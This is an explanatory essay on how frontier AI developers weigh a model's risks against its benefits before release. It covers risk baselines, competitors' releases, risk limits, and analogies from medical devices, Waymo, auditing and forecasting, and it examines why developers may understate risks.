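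Marginal risk is the risk a system adds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using it where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They advise developers to express it in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than the same percentage rise in deaths from sharks.

A model's assessed risk depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. For known biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic gives as an example baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline for weapons risks is a world without generative AI, according to METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The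 same comparison quotes Meta as asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, Meta's test has a moving baseline, because a model no longer uniquely enables a scenario once a rival's model offers the same help.

With a moving baseline, total risk can grow a lot even if no single release adds much. Suppose ten models are released in turn, and each raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000 compared with the models already available. Each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of one in 10,000, but together they have added one in 1,000. A fixed baseline, such as 2021, would reveal the total, but it may attribute to the newest model dangers that would remain if that model were withdrawn.

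### "Others will release it anyway"

A developer can also argue that its model adds almost no marginal risk because a rival has released, or soon will release, an equally dangerous one. This argument is sound if the rival's model is already available, attackers can get it just as easily, and the new model is no more useful to them.

The argument that a release adds no risk because a competitor will release an equally dangerous model is much weaker when the competitor's release is only a prediction. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and each expects the other to release. Each calculates that its own release adds no risk, so both go ahead, and the public faces a danger that neither company admits to having caused. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers could behave recklessly partly because each expects its competitors to be reckless.

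Under the framework OpenAI revised in April 2025, the company may adjust the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) described the policy more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

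These conditions rule out a release based only on a guess about a rival's plans. They also require OpenAI to compare its safeguards with another company's, which it may know little about. If several developers had the same clause, one careless release could let all of them lower their protections to just above the careless company's level.

Anthropic's policy allows a broader version of the argument, in which its own risk looks lower in light of the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. If Anthropic relies on this when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Even then, it has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

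A developer that discounts its model's risks because a rival will soon release an equivalent should discount the benefits too. If the rival's release is three months away, withholding the developer's model would prevent little harm, but it would also delay most of the benefits by only three months. A developer that counts the rival's release when estimating risk, but still claims the full value of every future cure, is assessing risk against a baseline that includes the rival's model and benefits against one that leaves it out.

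### A fixed limit or a weighing of risk and benefit?

A developer or regulator can set a maximum risk and refuse to exceed it whatever the benefit, or it can compare the expected benefit with the expected harm and accept more risk when the expected benefit is larger.

The best argument for a risk limit is that people set it before they know which model they will want to release. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong reasons to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and a limit set in advance leaves them less room to do so. It also requires action when estimated risk exceeds it, and protects people who would suffer from a disaster but receive little of the benefit. Because the limit applies regardless of a model's benefits, a developer cannot meet it by exaggerating them.

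The best argument for weighing benefits against risks is that refusing a release can also lead to deaths. If a model would help doctors prevent 50,000 deaths, a rule that ignores those deaths is not obviously more cautious than one that counts them. A limit based only on risk would also permit or forbid two equally risky models alike, even if one might transform medicine and the other writes advertisements.

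Setting a risk limit can also involve weighing benefits, because somebody has to choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues describe three ways to do so: study the risks people accept in daily life, copy another industry, or compare costs and benefits. A regulator that sets a looser limit for a more valuable technology has weighed the benefits once, in advance, for the whole technology. The disagreement is therefore often about who should weigh benefits, and whether to do so before anyone has a particular product to sell.

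Copying risk limits from other industries does not produce a single answer. Many regulators accept a one-in-a-million chance per year that a given individual will die. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is near the strict end, and a British limit for transporting dangerous substances is near the lenient end.

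Shipping regulators tried to include benefits explicitly. They used company revenue in aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, to estimate how much benefit society receives for each death it accepts. They then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues note that this method would suit AI badly, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as a basic scientific discovery. Revenue could also overstate benefits, since a product can sell well and still harm people who never bought it.

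Both methods need an estimate of risk, and estimates for frontier AI are poor. A fixed limit may also encourage a developer to produce an artificially low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step towards a disaster, so that no assessor controls the total. For biological weapons, one person might estimate how much a model helps with obtaining materials and another how much it helps with producing the agent. For now, Koessler and colleagues would let risk limits inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding a limit could, for example, oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to refuse permission.

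### Which rule do the major developers use?

| Developer's document | Rule for going ahead | Baseline for added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Explains whether benefits justify the risks, with a stricter rule in some competitive situations | For new biological and chemical weapons, for example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No release if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level | For novices making known biological or chemical weapons, tools available in 2021 |
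| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, with an adjustment for rivals | For the same threat, tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Capability levels call for safeguards | For weapons risks, a world without generative AI |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Stops development if it cannot reduce a critical risk | Whether the model "uniquely" enables the threat |

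The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta reflect the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

Anthropic's policy is the clearest example of weighing benefits against risks. In an earlier version, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Under the current one, it considers whether the benefits justify the risks. Something close to a limit still applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay its work until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If all its competitors with models at that level could make such arguments, it would delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. These commitments depend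 on Anthropic's own interpretation of evidence about other companies.

OpenAI's documents describe a limit on acceptable risk but don't give a number for it. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm and the strength of its safeguards when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The framework has no step for adding up benefits. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls one of the company's standards "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

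A limit can also depend on rules the developer has not written yet. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra had come close to the Critical cyber threshold. Two weeks later, the company announced that Astra had met the threshold and described the safeguards it would require. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before reaching this point. Even so, OpenAI decided both what the limit required and whether its model satisfied it.

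Most of these thresholds also concern what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. Koessler and colleagues consider this sensible for now, because developers can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risks. They would use risk estimates to decide where to set the capability thresholds. They also accept that a company might keep a threshold that appears too lenient because the capability has substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. Benefits can therefore influence decisions even in a system based on limits.

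### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how much a benefit can justify. Suppose a release is certain to produce $10 billion of benefits and has some probability of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by $10 trillion. It cancels the benefit when:

probability = $10 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

On average, the release does more good than harm only if the probability is below one in 1,000. All the figures here are illustrative.

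If the $10 billion has only a 50 per cent chance of appearing, the expected benefit is $5 billion and the break-even probability falls to 0.05 per cent. Uncertainty about the risk matters even more. If a developer puts the chance of disaster between 0.01 and 1 per cent, the expected loss is between $1 billion and $100 billion, and the release can look anywhere from excellent to terrible. A reader who knows only that the risk is "low" cannot do this calculation.

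A full release that passes the break-even test may still be worse than a restricted one. Suppose full release has a 0.05 per cent chance of disaster, with an expected loss of $5 billion and a net benefit of $5 billion. A restricted release provides $8 billion of benefits with a tenth of the risk, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion and its net benefit is $7.5 billion. Full release therefore adds $2 billion of benefits but $4.5 billion of expected loss. With these figures, full release is better only if its chance of disaster is below about 0.02 per cent.

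The same method can be used to value a safeguard. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. If such monitoring cost $1 billion and lowered the chance of a $10 trillion loss by 0.02 percentage points, it would reduce the expected loss by $2 billion and be worth the money.

Averages are a poor guide when the worst outcome is permanent. A society can make up for a bad investment with later good ones, but not if the loss destroys it. Any price put on human extinction would also be arbitrary, and a large enough one would make any benefit look trivial. This is one reason to combine the two rules by setting an absolute limit for the most extreme harms and weighing costs and benefits below it.

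### Who gains, and who bears the loss?

The calculation gives a dollar the same weight whoever gains or loses it, but the developer's own calculation counts only its shareholders' gains and losses. Suppose the developer keeps $2 billion of the $10 billion benefit as profit. The company is worth $500 billion, and its shareholders cannot lose more than that, even if the disaster costs the world $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 0.3 per cent, society's expected loss is $30 billion, which exceeds the $10 billion benefit. The shareholders' expected loss is only $1.5 billion, so the release is still worthwhile for them.

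Even when a model's expected benefits outweigh its risks overall, the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit. A patient who accepts a risky operation usually hopes to recover because of it, but people who never use a frontier model could die in an attack it made possible, without anyone having asked for their consent. Along with the overall balance, developers should therefore report which groups benefit, which groups face the risk, and whether anyone will compensate those who lose.

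### How the FDA weighs the benefits of medical devices

Medical regulators have long required companies to prove benefits. Under US regulations, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks. The company must also show that the device gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of its intended patients.

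Under the FDA's guidance for high-risk devices and new types of device, reviewers consider the type and size of the benefits, how likely a patient is to experience them and how long they last. For risks, they consider the severity, frequency and duration of harm and, for diagnostic devices, the consequences of wrong results. They also consider how uncertain the evidence is, what alternative treatments exist and which risks patients say they would accept. The guidance does not combine these factors into one score, so reviewers still have to use judgement, but companies know which evidence they have to supply.

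In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting them. The company had tested it on images from 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It correctly identified 87.4 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5 per cent of those without it.

Suppose a clinic uses such software on 1,000 diabetic patients, of whom 200 have the disease. It would find about 175 of them, miss 25 and send 84 other people to a specialist unnecessarily. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many patients would otherwise have seen a specialist. If specialists miss almost nobody and half the patients would have seen one, the clinic would have found about 100 cases without the software. If every patient would have seen one, the clinic would find fewer cases with the software than without it.

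Most medical AI devices reach the US market without this test, through a procedure in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The fuller test would be hard to apply to a whole frontier model, because it depends on a stated use and a defined group of patients, but it could be applied to individual claims. If a developer wants credit for improving diagnosis, it can name the condition and the patients, and compare the model with the care those patients receive now.

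### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Federal rules don't require it to prove that they are safer than human drivers before it carries passengers, but it has to report certain crashes to the government. It has also published some of the most detailed evidence for any benefit claim about AI.

In a 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crashes its cars had over 56.7 million driverless miles with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 99 per cent. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare, but even its lower end is a substantial improvement. The cars also had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo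 later reported a reduction of about 90 per cent in serious crashes over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

Estimating the human crash rate to compare with Waymo's involves judgement. Waymo has to report its own crashes, but American officials estimate that police never hear about roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes, so researchers often raise the human rate to compensate. If they raise it too far, the cars look safer than they are. For example, an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes calculated with this adjustment would be about 71 per cent without it, which would still favour the cars.

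An average human driver may also be the wrong comparison, because the average includes drunk drivers and old vehicles. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Claims data mostly cover crashes for which the car's operator was liable, so the result reflects fault more than total danger. Neither study accounts for the extra travel that cheap taxis may encourage. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a bus, which is generally safer than a car, may be no safer in a Waymo.

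The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Human drivers in the United States are involved in about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate 56.7 million miles would produce less than one death. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

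A good average safety record can also hide a particular fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. A crash comparison might not reveal the fault until a car hit a child, so a regulator needs reports of dangerous behaviour as well as accident rates.

Frontier developers cannot use Waymo's method for catastrophic risk, because there is no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a normal rate. They could use it for everyday claims, such as that a model makes fewer coding errors than programmers do. Waymo's studies specify the distance driven, the comparison group and the margin of error, but few benefit claims about frontier models include comparable details.

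### Arguing benefit and fairness beside safety

*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*, by Zoe Porter and colleagues at the University of York, keeps the structure of a safety case but broadens the argument. The top claim is that using a particular system for a stated purpose in a stated setting is ethically acceptable. For a taxi service, the argument would cover whether the service is worth having and whether its risks fall on the right people, which an ordinary safety case would not.

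Below this, the developer argues that the system benefits people, does not cause unjustified harm, and respects people's control over their own lives. The familiar safety argument is part of the argument about harm. In a separate argument about justice, the developer examines how the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's freedom are distributed among everyone affected. Transparency supports all of these arguments, because outsiders need to inspect claims in order to challenge them.

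Porter and colleagues apply the pattern to an imaginary robotaxi service in a city centre. The operator might show that passengers get cheaper and safer journeys. It would also have to consider pedestrians, who share the risk without using the taxis, and human taxi drivers, who may lose their income. If the cars detected wheelchair users less reliably than other pedestrians, the operator would have to correct the problem or explain why the distribution of risk was still fair, even if the overall accident rate was low.

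The pattern makes it harder to hide one group's losses inside an average, but it does not set how many cheaper journeys justify one injury, and affected groups may disagree about what is fair. The pattern also needs a stated purpose and setting, which a general-purpose model lacks. A frontier developer could start with one use, such as giving a cyber-capable model to hospitals' security teams, and then argue separately about the patients whose records become safer and the organisations that attackers could target if the model leaked.

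## Why might a developer overstate benefits or understate risks?

The developer supplies most of the figures used to compare benefits and risks. In the break-even example above, lowering the estimated chance of disaster from 0.2 to 0.05 per cent turns an unjustified release into a justified one, and the company that makes the estimate also profits from the release. It can make a submission look too favourable without lying, for instance by leaving out bad results, choosing easy tests or hiring agreeable auditors. It may also sincerely believe figures that are too favourable. Researchers have measured these problems in other industries. For AI companies, the evidence is mostly individual episodes, which show that the pressures exist but not how much they distort submissions.

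### Leaving out bad results

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why buyers should treat a seller's silence as a bad sign. Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally likely, and a developer can prove its score by publishing its test records. If nobody publishes, a regulator will assume that each developer has the average score of 50. Developers that score above 50 therefore publish. The regulator now knows that the silent ones score below 50 and assumes an average of 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until every developer except the worst has a reason to publish. In theory, the regulator doesn't need a disclosure law as long as it assumes the worst about anyone who stays silent.

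This reasoning fails if the regulator can't tell whether a developer has a score, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose three quarters of developers have run the test, and the rest haven't but can't prove that they haven't. Developers that scored below 33 then do better by staying silent. Half of the silent developers are untested and would average 50, while the other half scored poorly and average about 17. The regulator's best estimate for any silent developer is therefore 33, so a developer that scored 5 is treated as if it had scored 33.

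Frontier AI is closer to Dye's version, because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run. The methods are also new, so a developer can plausibly say that it never tested for something. The EU Code requires a Model Report to include every relevant test result, but the AI Office can notice a missing result only if it has reason to think the test took place. Readers may also be too trusting. In a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people with low numbers to report often withheld them, and recipients overestimated the withheld numbers.

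Medicine has the best measurements of selective disclosure. A drug company seeking approval in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, but journals may publish only some of them, so researchers can compare what the regulator saw with what doctors saw. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) made this comparison for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

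| FDA's view of the trial | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94 per cent) appeared positive. The FDA considered only 51 per cent of all the trials, including unpublished ones, positive. The published results made the drugs look 32 per cent more effective than the full set did.

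*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 105 trials and found ten that changed from negative to positive when published, because the article omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the trial's main outcome with a secondary one. An AI developer could do something similar by measuring a dangerous skill in ten ways and highlighting the one on which its model scored lowest.

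Psychiatric News reported that each antidepressant still did better than a placebo when the researchers included the unpublished trials. The 2008 study also could not establish whether companies had held back bad results or journals had rejected them. The problem also varies between types of drug. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* found that four of 24 trials were unpublished, but the link between a trial's result and its publication was not statistically significant.

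Selective reporting of antidepressant trials has since decreased. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported 47 per cent of the negative trials, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs, and published results exaggerated the drugs' effect half as much. In the meantime, journals and legislators had begun requiring companies to register trials and report the results. These rules may explain the improvement, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and four drugs are a small sample.

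Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for AI, because no public register lists the tests developers plan or run. The AI Office could in principle compare the Model Reports it receives with the system cards the same companies publish.

### Choosing a test that is easy to pass

A developer can gain an advantage even if it reports every result honestly. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) demonstrated this with a prosecutor who designs an investigation and must report whatever it finds to a judge who knows its exact design. The same reasoning applies to a developer and a regulator.

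Suppose that 30 of every 100 models are safe, and that the regulator approves a model if it is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe. Without a test, the regulator would refuse all 100. With a perfect test, it would approve the 30 safe ones. The developers do best with a test that every safe model passes and that three in seven unsafe models also pass:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models (30) | 30 | 0 |
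| Unsafe models (70) | 30 | 40 |

The regulator approves 60 models, and half of them are unsafe. It knows that a model that passes the test has an even chance of being safe, which is the minimum its rule requires. If the developers made the test any easier, the chance would fall below even and the regulator would refuse every model.

In this example, the test does not help the regulator. Without it, the regulator would refuse every model and be right about 70 of them. With it, the regulator correctly approves 30 and correctly refuses 40, also 70 in total. Failing the test is reliable evidence that a model is dangerous, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

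A stricter standard removes most of the advantage. The largest share of models that developers can get approved is the share that are safe divided by the probability of safety that the regulator requires:

0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, or 60 models in every 100

If the regulator requires a 90 per cent probability, the result is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or about 33 models, of which only about three are unsafe.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also found that the person designing the test gains nothing from it if the decision-maker would already say yes. Suppose 60 models in 100 were safe. The regulator would approve them all without a test, so any informative test could only hurt the developers. A frontier developer in the EU is in a similar position, because it can release a model without the AI Office's approval. When release is the default, searching hard for evidence of risk mostly gives a developer reasons not to release.

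A developer that makes little effort at elicitation gets a test of the same general kind, though no real developer could design one to let through exactly three in seven unsafe models. Models that lack a dangerous skill pass, and so do some that have the skill but did not show it. Requiring the developer to publish all its results wouldn't solve this, because the developer still decides what to find out. Kamenica (2019), in a later review, notes that the outcome is the same if the persuader first chooses publicly how much to learn and then chooses which facts to reveal.

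The developer can also decide when to stop testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant, such as a drug company, that pays for evidence a little at a time. Once the evidence is just strong enough for approval, the applicant has no reason to continue, because another test costs money and might weaken the case. A regulator can demand more evidence, but if testing becomes too expensive, the applicant may abandon a product that deserved approval. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that leaving the decision to the applicant is best for society when evidence is expensive enough.

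Social welfare in the model is the combined payoff of the applicant and the evaluator, so that conclusion would apply to AI only if the evaluator's payoff included the losses of everyone a catastrophe might harm. Otherwise, it doesn't support letting AI developers regulate themselves, even though testing frontier models is expensive.

Real evaluators may also judge evidence less well than the ones in these models. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants playing researchers could use private information to select a favourable sample. They largely behaved as the theory predicted, but the participants playing evaluators did not. Those playing researchers always benefited from the chance to manipulate the sample.

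### Auditors whom the audited company pays

An outside audit should make it harder to hide or avoid bad results, unless the auditor depends on the developer. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit. They ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting plants had to be audited every year and chose and paid their own auditors.

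Gujarat already had rules to keep auditors honest. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

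The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers measured the pollution again for a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors received more money.

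At the plants that kept the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to make a false report of this kind. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

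Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system corrupted the reports, and that the new one did not simply attract more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

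Studies of other industries have found similar effects. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. Victor Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that testing stations with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

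Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, predicts the same for a market in AI audits. Before the 2008 financial crisis, he writes, a bank that could not get a top rating for a package of loans from one rating agency would take it to a more lenient one. The government had certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. Scholl adds that an auditor's mistake can harm other people far more than it harms the auditor. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of only $745,000.

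AI developers usually choose their outside assessors, but the evidence on whether this biases the assessments is anecdotal, and some of it suggests that it doesn't. METR, for example, has criticised both Anthropic's risk assessment and OpenAI's internal systems. To measure any bias, researchers would need to compare assessors chosen by the developer with assessors chosen by someone else, giving both the same access to the same model.

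### Is a bad forecast optimism or deception?

A developer's forecast can be too favourable because the people who made it sincerely expected things to go well. Researchers call this optimism bias, and they call it strategic misrepresentation when someone deliberately distorts a forecast to win approval.

Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied overstated benefits and understated costs in large public projects, whose promoters also have to predict costs and benefits before anyone can observe them. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, they found that about nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 45 per cent for rail, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20 per cent for roads. A later study found that rail projects attracted on average only about half the passengers their promoters had predicted. Road traffic forecasts were often wrong too, but did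 not show the same tendency to overestimate.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that if forecasters were making honest mistakes, some cost estimates would be too high and accuracy would improve with experience. But estimates were no more accurate than they had been 70 years earlier, and the researchers concluded that many promoters had misled the public on purpose. In later interviews, British planners said they had known that a budget was too low but found it hard to say so, because a higher figure would reduce the project's chance of national funding.

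Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau proposed a more innocent explanation in 2013. Suppose a government can build one of two railways, each of which will cost $100 million. Forecasters are honest but imprecise, and each estimate is equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million. The government builds the railway with the lower estimate. Three times out of four, at least one estimate is $80 million, so the average estimate for the railway it builds is $90 million. On average, the government spends $10 million more than it expected, even though the forecasters were unbiased.

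A developer can also understate risk by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one with the lowest measured risk. That version's result is probably partly luck, so its real risk will tend to be higher than measured, even if every test was fair.

A reader may be able to correct a forecast without knowing why it was too favourable, but a court may need to know the reason, for instance when it applies the good-faith exception in California's SB 53. Flyvbjerg's data show that promoters' forecasts are unreliable but cannot establish that a particular promoter lied.

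Developers also forecast what safety rules will cost them, and they have an incentive to overestimate. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, a 2000 paper by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, compared earlier estimates of the cost of 28 regulations with later assessments. The estimates of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. One reason was that companies found cheaper ways to comply once they had to.

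The study is weaker evidence of industry exaggeration than it may seem. It mainly examined estimates by government agencies, although agencies often rely on companies for cost information. Estimates of cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as too high, except for rules that used economic incentives such as tradable permits, where they were consistently too high. Many total costs were lower than estimated because the rules removed less pollution than expected, so the agencies had probably overestimated those rules' benefits too. A legislator who hears that a testing requirement would ruin an AI company has some reason to doubt the claim, but shouldn't assume that the requirement will be cheap and still achieve everything its supporters promise.

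### Competitive pressure on AI developers

A frontier developer that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams and more hostility between them can both increase the danger. The danger also increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skip precautions. The model assumes that being first is very valuable, which real companies may or may not believe.

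The evidence that competition has weakened safety tests comes mainly from people inside or close to the companies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with months previously. The report relied on people familiar with the process, and faster tests can also result from better tools. Infocom reports that OpenAI said its own pause in 2026 had hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI argues that common standards would keep the more cautious companies from falling behind. The argument is reasonable, but a company could also use it to excuse taking fewer precautions.

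A developer's own safety policy can discourage it from reporting a risk. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, declaring that a model had reached a high capability threshold would have required very expensive protections or even a pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic argued this discouraged it from making such a declaration, which could have given a misleading picture of the risk. Companies rarely describe their own temptation to understate a danger, so the argument deserves some weight, but it also suited Anthropic, which was explaining why it had dropped the commitment to pause. Without that commitment, a high rating has less serious consequences for Anthropic, but it could still alarm customers, investors and regulators.

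Policies that refer to competitors give developers another reason to misstate risks. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second allowed weaker protections if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund warn that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and then used this clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its model added little risk, even when it added more. A developer relying on such a clause would also benefit from describing a rival's model as very dangerous and poorly safeguarded.

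Anthropic has committed to making a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. This could spread good safeguards through the industry. However, Anthropic decides whether these conditions are met, and it saves money if it finds that either is not.

### Share sales and staff equity

Developers need large sums for computing power, and good news about a model can make investors willing to pay more. In a 1998 study, Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and T. J. Wong found signs of optimism in the accounts of companies about to sell shares to the public. Companies with the most aggressive accounting had stock returns about 20 per cent lower over the next three years than those with the most conservative, apparently because investors had trusted the early figures too much.

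The study examined accounting, and nobody has shown a similar pattern in AI safety documents. Securities law also reduces the temptation to overstate benefits or understate risks, at least in the prospectus.

Many employees of AI companies own shares or have a right to them, so the people who write a safety case may become richer if the model succeeds. Research on executives at other companies gives mixed evidence on whether this kind of incentive leads to false reporting. In 2006, Natasha Burns and Simi Kedia found that companies were more likely to misreport their accounts when the chief executive's stock options gained more from a rise in the share price, but they did not find the same effect for ordinary shares. In 2010, Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker compared chief executives in more closely matched companies and found no sign that equity encouraged accounting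 irregularities.

Options and shares can create different incentives because an option holder gains when the share price rises but loses nothing more once the option is worthless. An employee who cannot sell their shares for several years has some reason to avoid a scandal. Neither study shows how equity affects a safety researcher deciding whether a test result is serious enough to report.

### What encourages developers to be honest about risk?

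A developer that hides a danger may later be liable to the people it harms. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that careful safety records can protect a responsible developer by showing that it acted reasonably. They point out that American courts do not always accept common practice as a defence. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner was at fault for not fitting a working radio receiver, even though other owners did not usually fit one either. An AI company might similarly be negligent for omitting a cheap safeguard that all its rivals also omit.

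Kierans and colleagues support their argument with parallels from other industries and with earlier research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records can reduce liability. They did not measure whether AI developers that document more pay less. Written records can also be dangerous for a company, because a memo warning of a risk proves that someone there knew about it. A developer worried about lawsuits might therefore prefer not to investigate. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster that describes this kind of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

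Liability works poorly for the worst disasters, because shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what American nuclear operators have to pay for an accident. Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap does not limit the possible damage.

A developer that misleads people may lose their trust and their business. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company originally hoped that publishing its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies competed to have better safeguards. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, but they fear that some may use Anthropic's latest changes as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

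Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues have measured how much companies in other fields lose when misconduct damages their reputations. In a 2008 study of companies that falsified their accounts, they found that this loss was more than seven times as large as all the legal penalties. In an earlier study of companies that broke environmental laws, they found almost no reputational loss. A likely explanation is that investors and customers stop trusting a company that cheats them but often keep dealing with one that harms strangers.

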